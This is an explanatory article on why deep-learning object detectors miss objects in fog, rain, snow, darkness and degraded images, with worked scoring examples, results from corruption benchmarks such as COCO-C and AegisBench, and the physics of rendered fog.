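# Object detector failures in bad weather, darkness and degraded images, and the datasets built to measure and reduce them

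## What object detectors do and which viewing conditions make them fail

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes marking the objects it finds, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers build detectors into automatic braking and self-driving systems, and engineers use them in traffic cameras, drones and robots. Since the mid-2010s, most detectors have been deep neural networks, which learn from large sets of photographs on which people have drawn the correct boxes.

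These detectors work well on sharp, well-lit pictures. When fog, rain, snow, darkness, glare, blur or noise changes the picture, they miss many objects, often ones a person can still see easily. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) shows that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, no longer finds the objects in one photograph after snow is added to it. Fog, darkness and blur are perceptual factors, meaning viewing conditions that change how an object looks without changing what it is. Over the past decade, researchers have built many datasets to measure how much these factors worsen detection and to train detectors that are less affected by them.

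### How a detector turns a picture into boxes

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, represent a detection as a class and an area, which they describe by its width, its height and the coordinates of its upper-left corner. A detector may return dozens of detections for a busy street, each with its own score.

The network's backbone turns pixels into features, which are grids of numbers that represent edges, textures and parts of objects. The detection head turns these features into boxes, classes and scores. In most designs the head does not receive the pixels, so it cannot recover detail that the backbone missed in a dark or foggy image.

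Detectors fall into a few families. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues, 2021) separates two-stage detectors from one-stage detectors. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might hold an object, then refines and classifies each one. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and RetinaNet predict the boxes directly in a single pass. The review *Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles under Adverse Weather* (Tahir, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that engineers have traditionally chosen two-stage models for accuracy and one-stage models for speed. In 2020, DETR introduced the transformer, an architecture that relates every part of the image to every other part. It returns a fixed-size set of boxes without a separate step to delete duplicates. Open-vocabulary detectors have no fixed list of classes and return boxes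 for whatever objects the user names in a typed prompt.

### Scoring a detector by hand

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with true boxes drawn by human annotators. They measure how well two boxes match by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A predicted box usually counts as correct if it has the correct class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true box.

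In this example, four cars, A to D, stand well apart on a foggy street. Each true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high. The detector returns four boxes of the same size, all with the class "car", and none of them is near car D. The box for car C is 20 pixels too far to the right, so it overlaps the true box by 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels. Together the two boxes cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000 ≈ 0.67. The table lists all four boxes in order of confidence.

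| Score | Where the box lands | IoU | Right at 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 pixels to the right of car A | 0.82 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 40 pixels to the right of car B | 0.43 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 20 pixels to the right of car C | 0.67 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | on a bush | 0 | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right. Recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which a deployed system discards a box. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector keeps three boxes, for a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.50. Raising the threshold to 0.7 discards the box for car C, and recall falls to 0.25.

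Average precision (AP) avoids depending on any one score threshold by taking the area under the curve of precision against recall. As *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes, the evaluator matches each true object to at most one box, sorts all the boxes in the dataset by score, computes precision and recall after each box, smooths the curve so that precision never rises as recall grows, and measures the area beneath it. Here precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.25 and 0.67 from there to 0.50. Recall never exceeds 0.50, so AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67, or 0.42. The box on the bush doesn't lower AP, because it ranks below every correct box. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. AP50 and mAP50 use an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the standard score on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Papers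 usually report these scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

AP depends only on the order of the scores. If thicker fog halved every score in the table, AP would stay at 0.42, but a car with a score threshold of 0.5 would get no boxes.

Most studies of bad weather also report relative performance, which is the score under a condition divided by the score on clear images. If the same detector reaches an AP of 0.75 on this street in clear air, its relative performance in the fog is 0.42 / 0.75, or 56%. Michaelis and colleagues average the score over 15 artificial changes to the image, each at five strengths, and divide by the clean score to get a measure they call rPC. On COCO, Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to 18.2, an rPC of 50.2%. Cascade R-CNN, which has a more elaborate head, fell from 40.4 to 20.1, an rPC of 49.7%. Reporting both the raw scores and the ratio shows that Cascade R-CNN is the better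 detector in both conditions but loses nearly the same share of its score.

### A missed object is not a misplaced box

Cars B and D both count as undetected in the example, although the detector put a box in the wrong place for car B and returned no box for car D. A braking system might still react to car B's box, which is 40 pixels off.

Bolya and colleagues built their toolbox to distinguish such cases. It sorts errors into six types: wrong class, poor location, both at once, duplicate box, box on background, and missed object. To measure how much each type lowers AP, the software corrects only errors of that type and records how much AP rises. It corrects a poor location by moving the box onto the object, and a missed object by removing it from the count of true objects. In the example, moving the box onto car B raises AP from 0.42 to 0.75, while removing car D from the count raises it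 only to 0.56, even though missing car D is the more serious error on the road.

The choice of IoU threshold greatly changes how much location errors affect the score. Bolya and colleagues rescored the output of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object, at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Its location error rose from 6.2 to 55.1 points of AP, while its missed-object error stayed between 4.9 and 7.3. COCO's averaged score therefore depends heavily on exact placement, and a fall in that score under fog may come from looser boxes as well as from missed cars. To tell the two apart, researchers have to count the objects that received no box at all. Recall cannot do this, because it falls with every false negative, meaning every true object without a correct box. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) points out that a false negative can be a misplaced or misnamed box as well as a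 complete miss. Complete misses are also harder to study. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) predicts errors from the network's internal state at each predicted box, so it has to leave out missed objects, which have no box.

Some apparent detector errors are caused by mistakes in the labels. Bolya and colleagues traced 30 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident location errors on COCO, and 50 of its 100 most confident background errors, to bad annotation.

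### Air, light, camera and object

It helps to group the perceptual factors by where they arise on the way from the scene to the stored image.

| Where | Factor | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Fog | Contrast and colour fade with distance, so far objects disappear first |
| Air | Rain | Streaks cross the view, and wet roads add reflections |
| Air | Snow | Flakes hide small patches; lying snow covers markings and outlines |
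| Air | Dust | A coloured haze lowers contrast |
| Light | Darkness | Texture and colour sink into the sensor's noise |
| Light | Glare | Bright areas turn pure white, and stray light veils what is near them |
| Camera | Blur | Movement or poor focus smears edges |
| Camera | Noise | Random speckle covers surfaces and weak edges |
| Camera | Compression | Blocks and false edges replace fine detail |
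| Camera | Dirt or drops on the lens | Patches of the view go dark, soft or distorted |
| Object | Small size | The object fills only a few pixels |
| Object | Low contrast | The outline merges with the background |
| Object | Occlusion | Something else hides part of the object |

The groups overlap in practice. Rain is in the air, on the lens and on the road at once, and headlamps make its effects worse at night. Fog most impairs the detection of distant cars, which are already small in the image. COCO classes an object as small if its area is below 32 × 32 pixels, according to *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. A single word like "dark" also covers many conditions. Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, distinguish ten kinds of low light, including twilight, a single visible lamp, a room lit by a screen,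 and an object in shadow on a sunny day.

### Benchmarks made of clear pictures

Researchers came to the problem late, mainly because of the images they used. During the 2010s, they measured progress in detection on a handful of public benchmarks. Pascal VOC held annual contests on photographs of 20 kinds of object until 2012, and COCO followed in 2014 with 80 kinds. Loh and Chan found about 353 low-light images in Pascal VOC, or 1.34%, and about 565 in COCO, or 0.23%. If COCO's low-light images contain the usual number of objects, a detector could miss every object in them and lose at most about a quarter of a percentage point of recall, too little to notice in the overall score.

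Early driving benchmarks also covered few weather and lighting conditions. Mirza and colleagues stress that KITTI, which appeared in 2012 and became the standard test for self-driving research, contains only clear-weather scenes. The Cityscapes team recorded its street scenes by day and avoided heavy weather. Later driving datasets added some variety. Mirza and colleagues compared KITTI with nuScenes, Waymo and A\*3D, and found night scenes in all three later datasets, rain in two, and fog or snow in none.

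Loh and Chan blame research habits as well as a shortage of low-light images. Dataset designers analysed the number, scale and occlusion of objects but not the lighting, and many researchers assumed that a network would learn to handle dark images without special attention.

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is later used on. A model learns whatever patterns help on its training images, and some of those patterns don't hold in fog. It can still score well on a benchmark, because the test images normally come from the same collection as the training images.

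### Listing the hazards in advance

One response was to decide what a test set should contain before collecting it. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this with hazard and operability analysis, a method from safety engineering. They traced information through five elements: the light source, the medium the light crosses, the object, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. They described these elements with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium, and combined each parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". Experts wrote down what each combination could mean and what might go wrong. For example, "light source, intensity, more" gives a scene with too much light and overexposed objects. After a year they had 947 entries.

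They then checked three existing stereo vision datasets against the list. Stereo vision estimates distance from a pair of cameras, so the figures apply only loosely to object detection. Of 289 hazards that the experts judged relevant to the task, they found 76, about a quarter, in KITTI and fewer in the two indoor datasets. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together. Six stereo algorithms made more errors in the areas where hazards were marked than in the images as a whole, although gaps in KITTI's reference measurements weaken the result for that dataset. The list later grew to 1,470 entries, and *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) selects 954 of them as image hazards relevant to safety.

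No one can collect enough photographs to test hundreds of hazards separately, so in *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues merged the relevant ones into ten groups, including blur, overexposure, underexposure, occlusion, windscreen smears, and particles such as fog, rain and snow. They also merged hazards because the cause is often unclear from the image. Blur, for example, can come from movement or poor focus. They took frames from dashcam videos from around the world and rated each hazard in each frame as absent, low or high. The benchmark's hidden test set has 141 ordinary frames and 15 that a model should flag as too difficult, such as an upside-down street. These are few images for ten hazards at three levels. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduces a successor with more than 5,000 scenes.

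WildDash tests segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, but its results clearly show the effect of distribution shift. Zendel and colleagues trained the same network twice, once on Cityscapes and once on a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas, a more varied street collection. The Cityscapes model scored 63.8 on Cityscapes (in IoU averaged over classes) and 15.4 on the WildDash test set. The Mapillary model scored 27.4 on WildDash. Training on all 18,000 of Mapillary's public training images, about six times as many, raised that only to 29.8, so the variety of the images mattered far more than their number. How much of the fall is due to weather and light is unknown, because WildDash also differs from Cityscapes in its countries, roads and cameras.

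### Ways of measuring the loss

The main difficulty in this field is separating the effect of weather from everything else that changes with it. Some researchers alter existing photographs with noise, blur or artificial snow, as in Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. The scene and the labels stay the same, so the alteration alone explains any fall in the score, but the altered images may not look much like real weather. Others render fog or rain with a physical model of how droplets affect light, which is more realistic and still keeps the scene fixed. Simulators, fog chambers and repeated drives along one route can show how a known amount of fog or darkness affects a known scene, but they usually cover only a few scenes.

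Photographs from ordinary driving, such as those in BDD100K and ACDC, show how detectors perform in real conditions. However, a rainy street also differs from a dry one in its traffic and often in its location, and those differences affect the comparison. Tests of many detectors on the same images can establish whether newer or larger models fail less, and trials of special training, image cleaning and lower detection thresholds show how much of the lost performance engineers can recover. Track tests and crash investigations assess the whole car, so the results also depend on the radar, the braking software and the driver. They can establish that a car failed to stop for a pedestrian in the dark, but often not whether the detector was at fault.

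## Synthetic corruptions added to existing photographs

The easiest way to test a detector in bad conditions is to corrupt photographs that people have already labelled. Researchers take the test images of an existing dataset and apply a fixed list of corruptions to each one, such as noise, blur or artificial snow, at several numbered severity levels. The objects stay in the same place, so the original bounding boxes still apply.

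The method's one rule is that detectors must not be trained on the corruptions. A detector trained on artificial snow could learn that particular pattern of flakes, and its score would then be a poor measure of how well it handles conditions its makers had not foreseen.

### From naming objects to finding them

This test design comes from image classification, where a model names the main object in a picture without drawing a box around it. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) tested four networks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, using five types of distortion at graded levels. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. At one high noise level, the networks averaged less than 20% accuracy on images that people could still recognise easily. Low contrast had little effect, as did JPEG compression until the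 quality setting dropped below 10 out of 100. In one network, the small changes that blur made to the first layer's output grew into large changes by the last layer.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this kind of test into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C. It has 15 corruptions in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
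|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, giving 75 altered versions of every image. Where possible, the software varies the effect between images, for example by generating a new fog pattern for each.

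Fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for the difficulty of each corruption. They divided a model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early deep network, on the same corruption, then averaged the results. On this scale, where lower is better, AlexNet scores 100 and the later ResNet-50 scores 76.7. However, ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption adds, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

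### Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C

Michaelis and colleagues adapted the 15 corruptions for object detection by rewriting the code to handle pictures of any size. They applied the corruptions to the Pascal VOC 2007 test set and the validation sets of COCO and Cityscapes. Developers may tune their models on four further corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), which do not count towards the result.

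The main score is mean performance under corruption (mPC). If P(c, s) is the detector's score under corruption c at severity s, then

mPC = (1/15) Σ over c of [ (1/5) Σ over s of P(c, s) ]

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

Faster R-CNN's mean performance under corruption (mPC) on COCO-C is 18.2, which is the average of 75 scores on corrupted images and 50.2% of its clean score. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC and also reports this percentage.

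The same detector kept 60.4% of its score on Pascal-C (down from 80.5 to 48.6) but only 33.4% on Cityscapes-C (down from 36.4 to 12.2). Michaelis and colleagues point to the content of the images, since Pascal VOC has fairly simple pictures and Cityscapes has many small objects. Pascal-C also uses AP50, while COCO-C and Cityscapes-C average over stricter IoU thresholds, so a slightly misplaced box lowers the score less on Pascal-C. This scoring difference doesn't affect the comparison between COCO-C and Cityscapes-C.

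### Stronger backbones help and more elaborate heads do not

Michaelis and colleagues then varied the parts of the detector. The table shows some of their results on COCO-C, with the loss in points calculated from their scores. ResNeXt-101 is a stronger backbone than ResNet-101, which is stronger than ResNet-50.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
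| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

Faster R-CNN with a ResNeXt-101 backbone and Cascade Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone perform almost equally on clean images, but the first leads by 2.7 points on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the backbone. Hybrid Task Cascade did best, but it combines a strong backbone with a better head and extra training data, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

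The stronger backbones look less robust when measured by points lost than by the ratio of corrupted to clean scores. Every version of Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points. A better backbone raised both scores by about the same amount, and the ratio improved because the same loss is a smaller share of a higher score. Blur was the exception.

How much a corruption changes an image's pixels poorly predicts how much it harms detection. On Pascal-C, Michaelis and colleagues compared the detector's relative performance with the root mean square difference between clean and corrupted pixels. The two were weakly correlated (r = 0.45), and larger pixel changes tended to go with smaller losses in performance. Fog and brightness changes alter almost every pixel but preserve local outlines, while impulse noise alters few pixels but drastically reduces performance. Structural similarity, an index meant to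 reflect how alike two images look to people, was only a slightly better predictor (r = 0.48).

### Training on repainted photographs

Michaelis and colleagues also tried a remedy that follows the rule against training on the corruptions. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the textures of another, to give every training photograph the look of a randomly chosen painting. This preserves shapes but replaces the original textures, so a detector has to rely less on texture. They trained Faster R-CNN separately on the original images, the repainted ones, and both together.

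| Training images | COCO clean | COCO-C mPC | rPC | Cityscapes clean | Cityscapes-C mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on both original and repainted images gave the highest mPC on all three datasets and lowered scores on clean images by at most 1.7 points. The middle row shows that rPC can be misleading by itself. On COCO, the detector trained only on repainted images has the highest rPC but the lowest scores on both clean and corrupted images.

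Michaelis and colleagues tested the same three kinds of training on other data to find out whether the benchmark predicts behaviour in real weather. Foggy Cityscapes adds fog that thickens with distance to the Cityscapes street scenes. In its thickest fog, with an attenuation coefficient of 0.02 per metre, the ordinary detector's score fell from 36.4 to 18.7, while the detector trained on both kinds of image scored 26.2.

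The other check used real photographs from BDD100K, a large driving dataset with labels for weather and time of day. A detector trained only on clear-weather images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. One trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Adding repainted images raised the rain score by 0.4 points, the snow score by 0.6 and the night score by 1.0. Michaelis and colleagues warn that the weather in this dataset is often mild, and that images labelled "rainy" often show only wet roads. They did not test on real fog because the validation set had only 13 foggy photographs. Repainted images therefore helped on real photographs too, but the gains were large only on software-altered images.

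### Distortions that affect part of the picture

The 15 standard corruptions affect the whole image, but in a real photograph only one object may be blurred, such as a passing cyclist. *Benchmarking Performance of Object Detection Under Image Distortions in an Uncontrolled Environment* (Beghdadi, Mallem and Beji, 2022) used the object outlines in COCO to add three local distortions: motion blur on an object, poor focus in one area, and backlighting. It also applied seven global distortions, including rain and haze, with ten levels for each of the ten types.

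In tests of YOLOv4, Mask R-CNN and several sizes of EfficientDet, a one-stage detector, synthetic distortions cut detection performance by between 20% and 89.2%. Distortions of the whole image did more harm than local ones. YOLOv4-tiny, the smallest model, lost the most performance, 36.7% on average.

Beghdadi and colleagues then deliberately broke the usual rule against training on the test distortions, retraining YOLOv4-tiny with each of the ten distortions applied to 5% of the training images. Its scores on distorted test images rose by 31.5% on average and by far more at high distortion levels, nearly tripling under the strongest motion blur. They had also searched the COCO validation set by hand for photographs with natural faults, such as noise, blur, rain and backlighting. On these, the retrained model improved by only about 2.5% on average, and it became slightly worse on natural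 motion blur and rain. The comparison is rough because the natural faults were mild and some groups were tiny, with only 21 images of rain. It still supports the rule, since training on a synthetic distortion can greatly raise the score on that distortion with little benefit on naturally degraded photographs.

### Searching for people from drones

Rescue teams search large areas for missing people by running detectors on drone footage. They often search at night or after floods and fires, but the two standard datasets for the task, HERIDAL and SARD, contain only calm, clear daytime scenes. HERIDAL has very large photographs of wilderness taken from high altitude, and SARD has smaller frames of actors posing as lost or injured people.

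In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) applied nine corruptions to both datasets, each imitating an optical effect of a disaster at three severities. For smoke and dust, they blended the picture towards a haze colour using a standard model of scattering in air. For low light, they converted pixel values to approximate light intensity, scaled the intensity down, and added sensor noise that grows relative to the signal as the light fades. They also checked, on 20 images, that a stated quantity such as contrast or average brightness moves steadily from one severity level to the next for eight of the nine corruptions.

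They fine-tuned the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 (one-stage) and RT-DETR (a transformer) on clean images. For each detector and dataset, they chose the confidence threshold that best balanced precision and recall on clean validation images and kept it fixed in every condition, because a rescue team can't retune its system during a flight. The table gives recall at the highest severity.

| Condition | SARD: Faster R-CNN | SARD: RT-DETR | SARD: YOLOv11 | HERIDAL: Faster R-CNN | HERIDAL: RT-DETR | HERIDAL: YOLOv11 |
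|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.745 | 0.792 | 0.769 |
| Sun glare on water | 0.629 | 0.646 | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.682 | 0.653 |
| Muddy water | 0.180 | 0.074 | 0.191 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.163 |
| Standing water | 0.489 | 0.459 | 0.495 | 0.326 | 0.472 | 0.398 |
| Smoke | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.391 | 0.148 | 0.320 | 0.407 |
| Firelight | 0.407 | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.401 | 0.086 | 0.145 |
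| Dust | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| Rain | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| Motion blur | 0.398 | 0.329 | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Rain reduces recall by at most about 11% on SARD but eliminates nearly all of it on HERIDAL. The likely cause is that the software scales the length of rain streaks and motion blur with the size of the frame. The strongest motion blur spans 100 pixels in a HERIDAL image and 16 in a SARD image, although most people in both datasets are about the same size in pixels. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test streaks scaled to the size of the people, which would settle the question, and they advise against attributing the difference to altitude.

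Low light harms detection the most. At the highest severity, which removes about 95% of the light and corresponds to a dim dusk, no detector finds anyone in either dataset. mAP50, which counts boxes at every score, is also at or below 0.01, so the fixed threshold does not explain the failure. Two further training runs of YOLOv11 on SARD also scored zero. At the mildest severity, the images still contain usable information, since Faster R-CNN finds 45% of the people in HERIDAL, but RT-DETR finds none in the same images.

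The threshold matters more in other conditions. In the muddiest water on SARD, YOLOv11 has a recall of 0.191 but an mAP50 of 0.408. Average precision can hardly exceed the highest recall a detector reaches at any threshold, so the model must have placed correct boxes on roughly 40% of the people. The fixed threshold then discarded about half of those boxes.

To compare artificial darkness with real darkness, Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on 300 drone photographs from the VisDrone dataset, taken at dusk or night. It found 2 of 759 people. That is close to the result with artificial darkness, but the photographs show lit city streets instead of open country, and the researchers did not run a matching daytime test, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to darkness.

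They also fine-tuned each SARD detector on the two milder levels of low light. Recall at the strongest level, which was not in their training data, rose from zero to between 0.059 and 0.188. Faster R-CNN also improved slightly in the other corrupted conditions, while RT-DETR got worse in most of them. On the real night photographs, the fine-tuned YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people, compared with 2 before fine-tuning.

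Smoke and dust are another case in which a simple image measurement poorly predicts detector performance. At the highest severity, smoky and dusty images have nearly the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), but YOLOv11's recall on SARD is 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. Dust impaired detection more than smoke in all 18 comparisons across detectors, datasets and severities. The artificial dust is brown, patchier and grainier than the smoke, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these differences makes detection worse.

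Most corruptions cause missed detections, but glare also causes false detections. On SARD, the strongest glare raised Faster R-CNN's false detections from 33 to 655 and cut its precision from 0.967 to 0.513.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe the usual failure as silent, because an operator can't tell an empty field from one where the detector has missed everyone. To support this, they compared the boxes that a detector draws around the same person in the clean and the corrupted image. For YOLOv11 on SARD, the average overlap (IoU) stayed at 0.78 or more, even where few detections survived. However, a box whose IoU with the true box falls below 0.5 counts as a miss and drops out of the average, so some of the lost detections may have been misplaced boxes.

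### Severity numbers have no common scale

Synthetic corruption gives exact control and makes testing cheap, because the same 5,000 photographs can be reused for dozens of conditions without relabelling. The meaning of a given severity level is much less clear.

In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied 59 corruptions from three existing toolkits to COCO at five levels each and measured how far each altered image departed from the original. Two of the toolkits include a "Gaussian blur", but at level 1 one version leaves the image unchanged while the other noticeably blurs it. In the toolkit built for research on image quality, five of the 24 distortions produced no measurable change at any level.

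The severity levels in ImageNet-C are unevenly spaced, and a higher level sometimes changes the image less than a lower one. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions, changes the image more at level 2 than at level 5. It also moves parts of the object while the ground-truth boxes stay fixed, so the labels can no longer be assumed valid. Becker and colleagues warn that some of the measured loss is therefore labelling error. Elastic distortion is one of the 15 corruptions that count towards mPC.

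Labels can also fail when a corruption hides the object completely, because a benchmark still counts a miss when the detector couldn't reasonably have found the object. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test image classification, leaves out severity 5 because the target is often no longer visible.

The order of processing matters too. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) added noise to images before shrinking them to the detector's input size. The shrinking probably averaged out some of the noise, so the detector received less noise than the setting implied.

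How much accuracy detectors lose in synthetic darkness depends on the filter. In *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues (2023) darkened COCO images with a brightness factor of 0.2, and four detectors lost only 3 to 5 points of mAP. If that factor multiplies the stored pixel values, as such filters usually do, it corresponds to about 3% of the original light, darker than the 4.5% at which the AegisBench detectors detected no people. The comparison is loose, because people in AegisBench's drone images are small and Premakumara and colleagues' clean scores are unusually high for these models. An obvious possible cause of the difference is sensor noise, which AegisBench adds and a plain brightness filter does not. Vinaykumar and Kamasani list testing this as future work.

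### One average for unlike harms

A single average can hide large differences between corruptions. At the highest severity, YOLOv11 has a mean recall of 0.36 on SARD across the nine AegisBench corruptions, but its recall is 0.855 in rain and zero in low light. Equal weighting also doesn't account for how often each condition occurs. In mPC, pixelation counts as much as fog, and only four of the 15 corruptions belong to the weather group, one of which is a change in brightness.

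Michaelis and colleagues also left out Hendrycks and Dietterich's adjustment for difficulty. A corruption under which every detector fails therefore adds almost nothing to the differences in mPC between detectors, and their ranking depends mainly on the conditions in which they still work.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) rates each detector by its worst score across corruptions instead of its average. All 61 detectors tested on COCO have very low worst-case scores at severity 3, though those with better clean scores generally had better worst-case scores. However, one badly calibrated corruption can decide the result for every model.

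The synthetic tests may be more reliable for comparing models than these problems suggest. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes on the 15 corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Models that scored higher on one strongly tended to score higher on the other. However, these models label pixels instead of drawing boxes. The correlation also shows only that the models rank similarly on both tests, and a model could still lose far more accuracy in real fog than in artificial fog.

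### Filters that ignore distance

ImageNet-C simulates fog by overlaying random cloud-like patterns on the image, without accounting for how far away objects are. Real fog hides distant cars more than near ones, but this overlay may obscure both equally, so it can overstate the risk of missing near cars and understate the risk of missing distant ones. This matters less for a drone looking straight down, since most of the ground is at a similar distance.

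DetecBench, the detection half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, adds eight corruptions from a set that accounts for the scene's three-dimensional layout, including fog and two kinds of motion blur. The detectors failed almost completely under those three. Their scores under most other corruptions were lower but still usable. Detectors that did well on corruptions that ignore the scene's layout also tended to do well on the three-dimensional ones. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because severity 3 in one set may not match severity 3 in the other. The extra loss in fog, for example, could come from thicker fog as well as more realistic fog.

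## Fog, rain and snow rendered onto clear photographs

Weather renderers, unlike simple fog filters, estimate how far each part of a photograph is from the camera and add the fog or rain that would lie in between.

### The fog equation

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which makes the scene look paler.

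The attenuation coefficient β is the rate, per metre, at which fog removes light coming from an object. After a distance d, the share of light that survives, called the transmission, is

t = exp(−β·d)

The veil builds up in a similar way. Let A be the brightness of the lit fog. A thin slice of fog at distance x, with thickness dx, sends light A·β·dx towards the camera, and a share exp(−β·x) of it arrives. Adding up all the slices between the camera and the object gives A·(1 − t). If J is a pixel's brightness in clear air, its brightness in fog is therefore

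I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

Fog adds the same veil to two points at the same distance, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks to t times its clear-air value. The table shows a dark car (J = 0.1) against a road (J = 0.3) in fog with β = 0.02 per metre and A = 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Distance | Transmission | Car | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
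| 20 m | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

When the attenuation coefficient β is 0.02 per metre, contrast falls to 37% of its original value at 50 m and 14% at 100 m. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which transmission drops to 5%, which is 2.996/β, or about 150 m in this case. Fog by definition has a visibility below 1 km, so its β is at least 0.003 per metre.

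Distant objects vanish first because each extra metre of fog removes the same share of the remaining contrast. A car at 100 m in this fog has 37% of the contrast it would have at 50 m, and it also covers about a quarter as many pixels.

### Foggy Cityscapes and Foggy Driving

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used this equation to add fog to Cityscapes street scenes. The equation needs a distance for every pixel. Cityscapes provides stereo image pairs for estimating these distances, but the resulting depth maps have large holes and errors.

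To repair them, Sakaridis and colleagues discard depth values where the two images differ in colour. They divide the photograph into about 2,000 small patches and fit a flat plane to the remaining depth values in each. A patch with too few reliable values gets the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. The software then calculates the transmission and smooths it, but not across the edges of objects, so that the thick fog behind a car does not spill over its outline.

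The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, comes in several fog densities. Visibility is about 600, 300 and 150 m at β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, and 100 and 50 m in two thicker versions. At β = 0.02, the ordinary detector tested by Michaelis and colleagues scored about half as high as it did in clear weather.

Synthetic fog looks unrealistic on sunny scenes because their hard shadows and strong contrast remain visible through it. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected the 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images that had an overcast sky and for which the software had taken the value of A from a patch of sky. They added fog to another 20,000 images without this filter.

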